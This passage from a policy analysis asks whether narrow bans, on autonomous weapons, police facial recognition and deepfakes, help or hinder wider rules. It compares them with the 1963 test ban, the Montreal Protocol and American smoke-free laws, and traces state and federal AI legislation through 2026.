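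In 2011 the CCW almost adopted a weaker, American-backed protocol on cluster munitions that would have let countries keep many newer ones. About fifty governments refused, arguing that it would legitimise weapons that most of them had already banned. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may also have to decide in 2028 whether to accept a weak agreement, but they would have no strong treaty already in place.

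Diplomats have also moved a blocked text from a consensus forum to a vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions on exports of many kinds of weapon. Within days its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same only if they first had a finished text, so the two years spent working on one may help them even if consensus fails. Some would still hesitate, including South Africa, which wants a binding treaty but cautioned against taking the subject outside the convention.

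### Wider rules on military AI

Since 2023, governments have made several non-binding agreements about military AI in general, which includes software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets to a commander.

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. At the summit, the United States launched a political declaration under which governments should keep military AI lawful, test it, and make sure people can switch off systems that misbehave. More than fifty countries have endorsed it. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "blueprint for action" that about sixty countries supported and China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of about 85 countries signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

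Campaigners can claim some credit for this, because ten years of talks about autonomous weapons gave diplomats a vocabulary and trained a group of officials. The Dutch ambassador chaired the expert group while the Netherlands was promoting the summits, and South Korea was one of the three delegations that spoke most in the group's last session. The two governments also sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024, which passed by 159 votes to 2.

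The American declaration looks more like a substitute for a ban. In 2021 Washington had offered a code of conduct instead of a treaty, and the declaration is in effect that code. It covers more uses of AI than a ban on autonomous weapons would, but commits governments to less on each of them. The campaign for a narrow ban may therefore have led to wider rules by giving its opponents a reason to offer an alternative. But those rules are not legally binding, and offering them helped the United States resist rules that would be.

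There is a weaker case for linking the campaign to the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022 in talks on nuclear arms. The two leaders also gave up nothing, since neither country is known to have planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

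It is hard to measure whether the wider efforts took time away from a ban, but small delegations have a limited number of days for meetings. Panama told the September meeting that if the new mandate merely repeated the old one, it wanted at most five days of meetings, citing the crowded disarmament calendar in Geneva. Opponents have also weakened the wider texts. Stop Killer Robots complained that Russia, India, Britain and the United States had watered down the passage on autonomous weapons in the Pact for the Future, a UN declaration of September 2024. The final passage calls on governments to "advance with urgency" their discussions.

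### The weapons in use

Deen reports growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. Such lists probably overstate the number of fully autonomous attacks, since remote pilots control many of the drones. They may also miss some, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a drone attacked autonomously. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not say whether they had killed anyone that way.

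The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, five months before the campaign began, and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and has senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It bans none of them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can also rewrite it. Sari (2026) compares the directive's definition of autonomous weapons with the one in the Geneva talks.

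The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports on a memo of November 30 that sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. That is more than a year before the Geneva talks are due to finish.

A dispute in early 2026 showed the practical effect of having no ban. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract that forbade using them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in late February, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products,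 and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. This is a reasonable principle, but no American statute or treaty forbids fully autonomous weapons, so use for "all lawful purposes" included them. Had a ban been in force, the Pentagon could have accepted that restriction without giving a company any say over military policy.

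## What did one-use-at-a-time bans lead to outside AI?

The oldest city ban on police facial recognition is seven years old, so it can't yet show what narrow bans lead to over decades. Three older examples have run long enough: the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the open air, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the smoking restrictions that American towns began passing in the 1970s. Each covered only part of a problem at first. Nuclear testing continued for another three decades, the ozone treaty grew to cover nearly a hundred chemicals, and smoke-free laws reached 28 states and then stalled.

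### Nuclear tests move underground

Radioactive fallout made nuclear testing unpopular. An American test series in 1954 spread ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was turning up in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) turned fear of fallout into a campaign. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the pause in testing that Washington and Moscow had begun a year earlier.

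The two governments had discussed ending all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003, reissued for the anniversary) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, then refused to allow any in July 1963 because he thought inspectors would spy. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspectors. Negotiators finished it in ten days, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The heads of the American armed forces grudgingly supported it in return for an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories.

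The United States conducted more tests in the five years after the 1963 treaty than in the five years before. Boyer's comparison is a little unfair because the earlier period included a pause of nearly three years, but the treaty plainly did not slow weapons development.

In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Kimball and Boese conclude that the treaty reduced the pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race.

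Boyer lists other causes, including enthusiasm for nuclear power, the obscurity of nuclear strategy and the Vietnam War. By 1969, 63% of Americans named Vietnam among the most important problems and 2% named nuclear war. But Vietnam can't have started the decline, because the students disbanded almost a year before the big American escalation of February 1965. Better relations after the Cuban missile crisis might have started it, but they came at the same time as the treaty, so nobody can separate the two effects.

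A complete ban was probably not available in 1963, because Khrushchev refused any inspection, so the treaty probably did not displace one then. The harm came later, when the governments could have returned to the subject but few people were asking them to. At a July 1966 meeting of SANE's own board, nuclear tests and disarmament were item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters.

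Other writers see the treaty as a first step that worked. In Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, the historian Lawrence Wittner accepts that pressure fell after 1963 but still calls the treaty a turning point. Kimball and Boese call it a precedent for later disarmament treaties, and the documents partly support this. The preamble of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, recalls the promise in the 1963 text to seek an end to all tests. Latin American countries also signed a treaty against nuclear weapons in 1967, and the superpowers agreed to limits on missiles in 1972.

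Boyer is unimpressed by these agreements. He cites a researcher's finding that, despite the treaties, neither side had given up a weapons system except to replace it with a newer one. The Cuban crisis had also given both superpowers reason to make agreements, so the 1963 treaty may have been the first result of that change in mood rather than the cause of what followed.

In January 1991, the parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty met to discuss turning it into a complete ban on nuclear testing, but the United States and Britain opposed the change. Negotiations on a separate Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ended in August 1996 without the unanimous agreement required by the Geneva disarmament conference. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote that September, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). President Clinton signed the treaty (Council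 on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July (LiveNews.co.nz, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026), but 44 named countries must ratify it before it takes effect, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow threatened late last year to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of having already done so, which both deny. If those denials are true, only North Korea has set off a nuclear explosion this century. So 63 years after the partial ban, a complete ban more or less exists in practice but lacks the legal force its supporters wanted.

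### How the ozone treaty tightened

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays. The ban was popular, and American consumers had already been switching to other sprays, but wider rules did not follow quickly. A 1980 government plan to limit the remaining uses stalled, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again as more CFCs went into refrigeration, foam and solvents.

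The aerosol ban did help, but more slowly. American chemical companies had lost the spray-can market while their European competitors kept it. By 1986 the American companies feared that Congress would again regulate only them, so they came out in favour of international limits. DuPont, the largest producer, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling.

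The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was modest. Developed countries had to halve their use of CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, and freeze their use of halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers. Then the parties tightened it repeatedly:

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Complete end to CFCs and halons by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones; ten more CFCs and two other chemicals added; a fund set up to pay developing countries' extra costs |
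| 1992 | Earlier deadlines; new controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide, and on HCFCs, the first generation of CFC substitutes |
| 2016 | Gradual cuts to HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The 2016 change, agreed in Kigali, is the most striking because it used an ozone treaty to deal with a different problem.

Scheduled review is one of four features that help to explain why the protocol tightened. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years, using panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. Megumi Seki of the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, described the method as "a step-by-step, not a cold-turkey approach" in Mongabay's *Ever evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021). The Marine Mammal Commission's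 *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that the parties opened their 1990 decision by stating that they had acted on these assessments.

The panels mattered because the parties could tighten controls quickly. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which countries must ratify, but the parties can set a stricter timetable for a listed chemical by "adjustment", which takes effect automatically (Earth Negotiations Bulletin). The adjustments of June 1990 became binding the following March, while the amendment agreed at the same meeting did not come into force until August 1992. The parties adjusted the protocol six times between 1990 and 2007, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019).

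The treaty's trade measures discouraged countries from staying out. Article 4 required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later to stop exporting to them. A country that stayed out to profit from selling CFCs would have had almost nobody to sell to. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives this threat much of the credit for the treaty's membership, which now includes every country.

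The producers also had substitutes to sell. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and after that a faster timetable helped sales of its replacements. When HFCs became the next target, American companies had newer refrigerants ready and supported the cuts. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) links substitutes with reviews, because industry engineers on the technology panels reported which uses could do without CFCs. Their reports gave governments the confidence to set deadlines, which companies then beat.

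New evidence of ozone damage also helped to tighten the Montreal Protocol. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and firm evidence that CFCs caused it came only around the time the treaty was signed and just after. Governments might have tightened almost any treaty in those years, but one without reviews and adjustments would have taken longer to tighten, and some members would not have ratified the stricter version.

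### Smoke-free towns and the tobacco lobby

American smoking restrictions spread upward from towns and cities. By 2001, 3,292 municipalities restricted smoking in at least some public places or workplaces, according to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012). Thirty-two states also passed some restriction on smoking in restaurants between 1975 and 2000.

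Shipan and Volden tested whether the local laws had made state laws more likely, and found no effect on average. The average hid two opposite effects. Their main explanation is how professional the state legislature is, meaning how well it pays its members, how many staff they have and how long it sits. They estimated the chance that a state would restrict smoking in restaurants in any given year:

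| Legislators' yearly salary | No local restaurant laws | Local laws cover half the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Almost 0% |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

The pressure valve effect was the stronger of the two where legislators were unpaid, and in just over half of the states overall. Full-time legislators with staff could study the local laws and copy them. The strength of health lobbies made a similar difference to state laws against selling loose cigarettes. Where the lobbies were weak, extending local rules to another 10% of the population cut the odds of a state law by 56%, and where they were strong, it raised the odds by about 16%.

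If these results carry over to AI, city bans on facial recognition should help produce state laws in states with full-time legislators and strong privacy groups, such as California and Massachusetts. Massachusetts fits this prediction, though its law was weaker than the city bans. Maine is a counterexample, because its part-time legislature passed a strict law after Portland's ban.

In 1985 tobacco companies began asking states to forbid local rules stricter than the state's own, according to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025). The companies had more influence in state capitols than in hundreds of town halls. Mowery and colleagues found that the industry's bills often appeared soon after the first towns in a state had passed tobacco rules, and that many combined this preemption with a weak state law full of exemptions. In public the industry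 asked for a "level playing field" between businesses in different towns. At the peak in the 1990s, more than 31 states preempted some kind of local tobacco rule, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*.

The number of states that preempted local smoking restrictions then fell, while comprehensive state laws, which ban smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars, spread quickly:

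| End of year | States with a comprehensive law in effect | States preempting local smoking restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0 | 18 |
| 2004 | 3 | 19 |
| 2011 | 26 | 12 |

The first column comes from *Stuck in Neutral*, a study of state laws from 2000 to 2014. The second combines Mowery and colleagues' counts with the 2004 figure in CDC's *Preemptive State Smoke-Free Indoor Air Laws* (2005). In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal its preemption and the first to pass a comprehensive smoke-free law.

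Preemption reduced local lawmaking while it lasted. In Illinois, Chakraborty and colleagues counted two localities that passed smoke-free workplace laws under preemption and 27 that did so after the state repealed it in 2005. In Louisiana, they counted none under preemption and 21 after repeal. Preemption may also have slowed the change in opinion that local laws bring about. Mowery and colleagues found that smokers in states with preemption were less likely to support smoke-free rules, after adjusting for region, taxes and the state's own smoking laws. They suggest that residents of these states missed the local debate and the experience of living with a ban. The study compared states at one point in time, so the difference may partly reflect attitudes that made preemption easy to pass.

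Some states that preempted local smoking rules still passed strong laws of their own. South Dakota and Utah barred local workplace smoking rules throughout 1999–2021 but made workplaces, restaurants and bars smoke-free statewide. Preemption did the most damage where the state replaced local rules with little or nothing.

Statewide smoke-free laws have stopped spreading. The American Lung Association's *Smokefree Air Laws* page counts 28 comprehensive state laws and none approved in the past 11 years. Only three of the 17 southern states had one in 2014. Another 22 states depend on local laws, where these exist and the state allows them. In July 2026, 1,228 cities and counties required workplaces, restaurants and bars to be completely smoke-free, according to the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *Media Inquiries*. Congress has never passed a general smoke-free law. In 2009 it gave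 the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes themselves but forbade it to ban them. That law owed at least as much to lawsuits against the industry and worries about teenage smoking as to smoking rules for restaurants.

### Four features and the AI cases

These histories suggest four questions to ask of any narrow ban. Does it include a scheduled review? Can the affected industry sell or do something else? Can people still see the harm after the first step? And can opponents appeal to a higher government?

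| Case | Scheduled review | Substitute for industry | Harm still visible afterwards | Opponents' route upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | None | Underground tests, which kept the weapons programmes going | No | None; the military got its terms written in |
| Montreal Protocol | At least every four years | New chemicals | Yes, as the ozone hole grew | None, and leaving meant losing trade |
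| Local smoke-free laws | None | Bars could trade without smoke; tobacco firms had no substitute | Yes, wherever smoking was still legal | State legislatures |
| City facial recognition bans | Rare; some bans simply expired | Searches by other agencies; tools that ignore faces | Seldom | State legislatures |
| US deepfake laws | None | Image tools with safeguards; labelled ads | Yes | Federal courts and Congress |
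| EU prohibited practices | Every year, but a new ban needs new legislation | Image tools with safeguards | For sexual deepfakes | None; companies lobby to reopen the Act |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Conference about every five years | Piloted drones | Hard to tell from other war injuries | Not needed, since any state can veto |

A substitute helps a ban expand only if it ends the harm. DuPont's replacements for CFCs spared the ozone layer, or at least damaged it less, so the company gained from a stricter rule. Underground nuclear testing kept the arms race going and gave the weapons laboratories a reason to resist the next treaty. The workarounds for facial recognition bans look more like underground tests, because a search by a neighbouring police force identifies the same person and the police have no reason to want a broader ban. Safeguards on image generators look more like DuPont's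 replacements, since a company that already blocks fake nudes loses little under the EU's ban or Minnesota's and may want careless rivals to face the same rule.

Like the test ban, a ban on police facial recognition also makes the searches that continue harder to see. Most people never learn that police searched for their face. Sexual deepfakes are more visible because each new tool creates victims who complain, and the rules on them have kept widening.

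Only the EU has anything close to the Montreal Protocol's reviews, but it has no equally quick procedure for adding bans. The Commission can add high-risk uses to the AI Act by itself, much as ozone negotiators can adjust a timetable, but a new ban is beyond its powers. The reviewers also have no permanent technical panel to tell them which companies could manage without a given practice. In place of a review, a public scandal and a bill already under negotiation led to the nudification ban, and campaigners can't count on having both again.

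Like the tobacco companies, American opponents of AI rules can ask a higher level of government to override rules made below it, and they are doing so at both the state and federal levels. The smoking case suggests that a law preempting local rules can last for decades in some places, and that supporters of local rules can get one repealed.

The comparison is suggestive at best. Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, and the three older cases cover only three of them. The cases also differ in too many other ways to show which feature made the difference. Scholars disagree even about Montreal, where Barrett stresses trade and Parson the technology panels. Including other examples would also change the comparison. The UN climate treaties copied Montreal's scientific assessments and regular meetings, but coal and oil had no cheap substitutes at the start and world emissions kept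 rising, so reviews are not enough on their own. The ban on blinding lasers has not expanded to cover other weapons.

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging of the three cases but the least like a narrow ban. It limited the total quantity of a chemical, whatever people used it for, so it is closer to a cap on the computing power used to train AI models than to a ban on police face scanning. The American rule on spray cans does resemble a narrow ban, and the United States took nine years to get from that rule to a treaty to protect the ozone layer.

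## Are narrow bans offered as a substitute for wider rules?

Campaigners against nuclear fallout and indoor smoking mostly saw a partial ban as a first step, but many people in the AI debate want governments to regulate only particular uses of AI. Some of them favor a narrow law partly because it makes a wider one seem unnecessary.

### The case for regulating uses

In May 2023 Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, asked a US Senate committee to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Andrew Ng compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. *Innovation Can’t Win*, an autumn 2024 article in the newsletter of Ng's education company, calls for "restricting applications, not the underlying technology that enables them".

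The best reason for this position is that harm from a use is easier to identify than harm from a model. If a lender's software turns down qualified applicants because of their race, a court can identify the victims and the culprit. Nobody can say how much harm a newly trained model will do, so legislators who write rules for models have to guess, and researchers suffer if the guess is wrong. The newsletter attributes Apple's delayed AI features in Europe and Meta's decision to restrict Llama 3's image abilities there to regulation. The Meta example is weaker than it looks, because the newsletter cites privacy law as the obstacle, and privacy law regulates use.

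Many uses of AI also have a regulator already. *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation* (Diallo, 2023) would leave recommendation software in investment apps to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the same kind of software on social media to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2023 the US consumer finance regulator told lenders that a decades-old credit law already required them to explain refusals made by AI.

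*AI Regulation*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, adds that specific bills can pass. Congress has failed to agree on a general AI law, but it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers nonconsensual intimate images, almost unanimously. Stimson also doubts that one law could sensibly cover both job losses and new bioweapons.

Neither Diallo nor Stimson wants narrow rules instead of wider ones. Diallo calls general regulation "crucial and necessary", and Stimson hopes that state experiments will prepare the way for a federal law. Even Ng's principle, taken literally, rules out only laws about models. A single law on every use of AI in hiring, lending and housing would be wide but would still regulate applications. People who invoke the principle against such a law need another argument, such as the cost of compliance.

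### Risks that come before any use

The main objection to regulating only uses is that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. Thieves might steal its weights, the numbers that training produces. A company might run a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, or lose control of it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that legal development work could create serious risks to public safety. A ban on building bioweapons with AI can punish only after the fact, so it is little help if the offender is dead or abroad.

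Rules on uses are therefore incomplete, but that doesn't show that rules on developers work. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and Bullock notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a cursory one.

### California: eighteen signatures and a veto

On September 29, 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety policies, keep the ability to shut a model down and answer to a new state board.

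Newsom had signed 18 other AI bills that month, including the two election deepfake laws that a federal judge struck down within a year, according to the National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he spoke well of the legislature's bills on deepfakes, privacy and other current risks. He objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operates in "high-risk environments", which is close to Ng's argument. He also warned that a law on only the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

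Newsom presented the narrow bills as the better kind of regulation, but it seems doubtful that he would have signed SB 1047 without them. Startups, large technology companies and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill, and CBS News reported that Newsom had told a software conference earlier that month that it could have "a chilling effect on the industry". Legislators passed both kinds of bill, so they had not treated them as alternatives. The signed bills probably made the veto easier to defend, but I see no evidence that they did more.

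Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which drew on a report he had commissioned after the veto, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, so Newsom's complaint about ignoring smaller models applies to it too. The two bills differ in the burden they place on companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, had described most of the vetoed bill's safeguards as requirements to have a policy, publish it and follow it. SB 53 kept roughly those requirements and dropped the shutdown requirement and the board.

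If the narrow bills displaced SB 1047, they delayed the wider law by one year and weakened it. New York then passed a law similar to the weaker version, and Illinois followed in July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The Illinois law added outside audits.

### Texas: the bans outlast the duties

In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican legislator in Texas, filed a broad bill, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. It would have required companies that built or used high-risk systems, such as hiring or lending software, to take reasonable care against discrimination and assess the systems' effects. It would also have banned some uses of AI, much as the EU does. Business groups and free-market think tanks attacked the bill as a copy of Colorado's law.

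Capriglione filed a much shorter version in March 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June. It dropped the duties on private companies for high-risk systems, leaving mainly a list of prohibited purposes, including inciting self-harm, unlawful discrimination and producing child sexual abuse material. It also limited the ban on social scoring to government agencies and removed a ban on reading people's emotions without consent. It prohibits discrimination only if the company intended it, so a firm that carelessly builds biased hiring software does not violate this law.

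The final law has a list of bans instead of wide rules. Displacement by the bans is a less likely cause than pressure on the whole bill from business and from a new administration in Washington that opposed AI regulation. The first draft contained both the bans and the duties, and both shrank at the same time. The bans could have displaced the duties only if legislators wanted some kind of AI law and would have accepted the duties had no shorter bill been available. Some may have felt that way, but without a shorter bill the legislature might equally have passed nothing.

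Another clause in the Texas law does more harm to wider rules by overriding city and county regulations on the use of AI. Tobacco companies also sought weak state laws that overrode local rules. The Texas legislature's first good chance to add to the list of banned uses will be its next regular session, which begins in January 2027.

### Colorado: a wide law shrinks without a ban

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024. Industry fought it, and Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Yet the law regulated uses of AI, so it should have satisfied anyone who objects only to rules on the technology.

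Colorado legislators first moved the start date of the state's 2024 AI law from February to June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department then sued, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on May 1, 2026, and Governor Polis had signed it by May 14, so the 2024 law never took effect. The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

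The replacement drops the requirements to manage risk and assess a system's impact. From January 2027, a company must instead tell people when software materially influences a decision about their job, home, loan, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. Anyone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request human review. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. Both descriptions are fair. In CBS News's *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, says he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time.

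Colorado weakened its wide AI law because of cost, lawsuits and federal pressure. Nobody offered it a narrow ban in exchange, and the remaining law is still wider than any ban on a single use. The EU likewise proposed delaying its high-risk duties before anyone had suggested the nudification ban. Colorado's case suggests that Texas's duties might also have been weakened without a list of bans beside them.

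### Federal preemption and its exceptions

In the three states, people could only suspect a trade between narrow and wide rules. In Washington, successive proposals to override state AI laws have spelled out which laws would go and which would stay:

| Proposal | State rules it targets | State rules it spares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all AI-specific laws, for ten years | General laws that treat AI like anything else | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
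| Executive order, December 2025 | "Onerous" AI laws | Child safety, data centers, states' own use of AI (only in the bill it asks for) | In force, but cannot itself cancel a state law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development, and "undue burdens" generally | General laws, including those on children and fraud; states' own use | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of models, for three years | General laws; rules on what happens after release | Sponsors moved to a narrower bill |
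| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for the most advanced models | General laws; rules on uses; laws protecting minors; states' own use | In committee |

The executive order (Federal Register, 2025) singles out Colorado's law. The order created a task force of government lawyers whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from offending states.

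The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the fullest official statement of the use-by-use position. It recommends against creating a federal AI regulator, leaves regulation to existing agencies and would bar states from regulating AI development. But it would also limit rules on uses, because states could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that is lawful without it, or penalise a developer because somebody else misused its model.

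Those principles leave some of the bans already in force more open to preemption than others. City bans on police facial recognition look safe because they restrict a government's own use of AI. Laws against AI-made child sexual abuse material also look safe. Portland, Oregon's ban on face scanning in shops is more exposed, since a guard may lawfully recognise a shoplifter by eye. Election deepfake laws have the same problem, since a campaign can lawfully hire an impersonator. Minnesota's nudification law also looks exposed because it penalises toolmakers for images that users request. A rule's narrowness doesn't protect it from preemption, and the safest rules are those that protect children or bind only the government that passed them.

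### Did the exceptions split the opposition?

In 2025, offering exceptions failed to divide the moratorium's opponents. Republican senator Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a five-year version that exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, which matter to Nashville's musicians. Blackburn accepted, but withdrew within about a day because the exceptions did not protect enough, and moved to strike the moratorium entirely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, but that margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

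That vote also protected wider laws. Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier-model law, three months later, and the moratorium would have kept California from enforcing it. Children's groups, artists and state officials who wanted to save narrow laws had therefore helped to save a wider one. This is the clearest wedge effect in American AI politics, though it depends on the assumption that these groups changed senators' votes. Some senators objected to any federal override of state law, and the moratorium might have failed without the children's groups.

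A second attempt, in late 2025, also failed. The exceptions in the December order were a political concession after those two defeats, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*. They did not win over the groups they were meant to reassure. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* that the exception for child safety applies only to the order's request for legislation, not to the lawsuits and funding threats.

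Supporters of preemption want to separate the two kinds of law. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, says a federal framework should distinguish protections such as child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". It is harder to tell whether the White House wrote its exceptions to divide its opponents. Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act before the moratorium failed, so he may simply favour rules that protect children. Either motive would have led to much the same exceptions.

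The June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, showed why child-safety groups distrust such exceptions. It spared rules about what happens after a model's release. Laws in several states, including Idaho, that tell companies to keep chatbots from harming children seem to fit that exception, but a company may be able to comply only by retraining the model, and the draft counted training as development. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), when it threw out a California ban on selling meat from animals unable to walk because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate. Bullock thinks the draft would also have cancelled parts of Texas's law, which forbids developing AI systems for certain purposes, and Colorado's replacement law.

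So the coalition held together partly because the vague drafting threatened everyone in it. Bullock predicts that if a federal bill clearly replaced only the state frontier laws, most of the AI safety community and the children's advocates would support it or stay neutral. The draft also had opponents on the right. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

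Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with two more members from each party. The bill is close to what Bullock asked for. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws but preserves laws on uses and on minors. In return, large developers would face federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. These duties would apply to risks from models that a company uses only internally, which a ban on customers' uses does not cover. The children's groups would have less reason to oppose this bill, but the state laws they stopped defending would be replaced by federal ones of the same kind. The moratorium, by contrast, offered almost nothing in place of the laws it removed.

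No preemption statute had passed by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July, the FTC proposed declaring that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal rules, and EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. The threat of preemption led Colorado to rewrite its law before a court could rule on the suits against it.

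Democrats take control of the House in January. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state rules but not stronger ones. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) argues that the midterm results were a vote for AI guardrails and that the party should not wait until 2028 to pass them. A floor would remove most of the reason to bargain over exceptions, because a state could keep both its deepfake ban and a frontier law stricter than the federal one. But it would not create the single national standard that made preemption attractive to industry, so the companies may prefer no bill.

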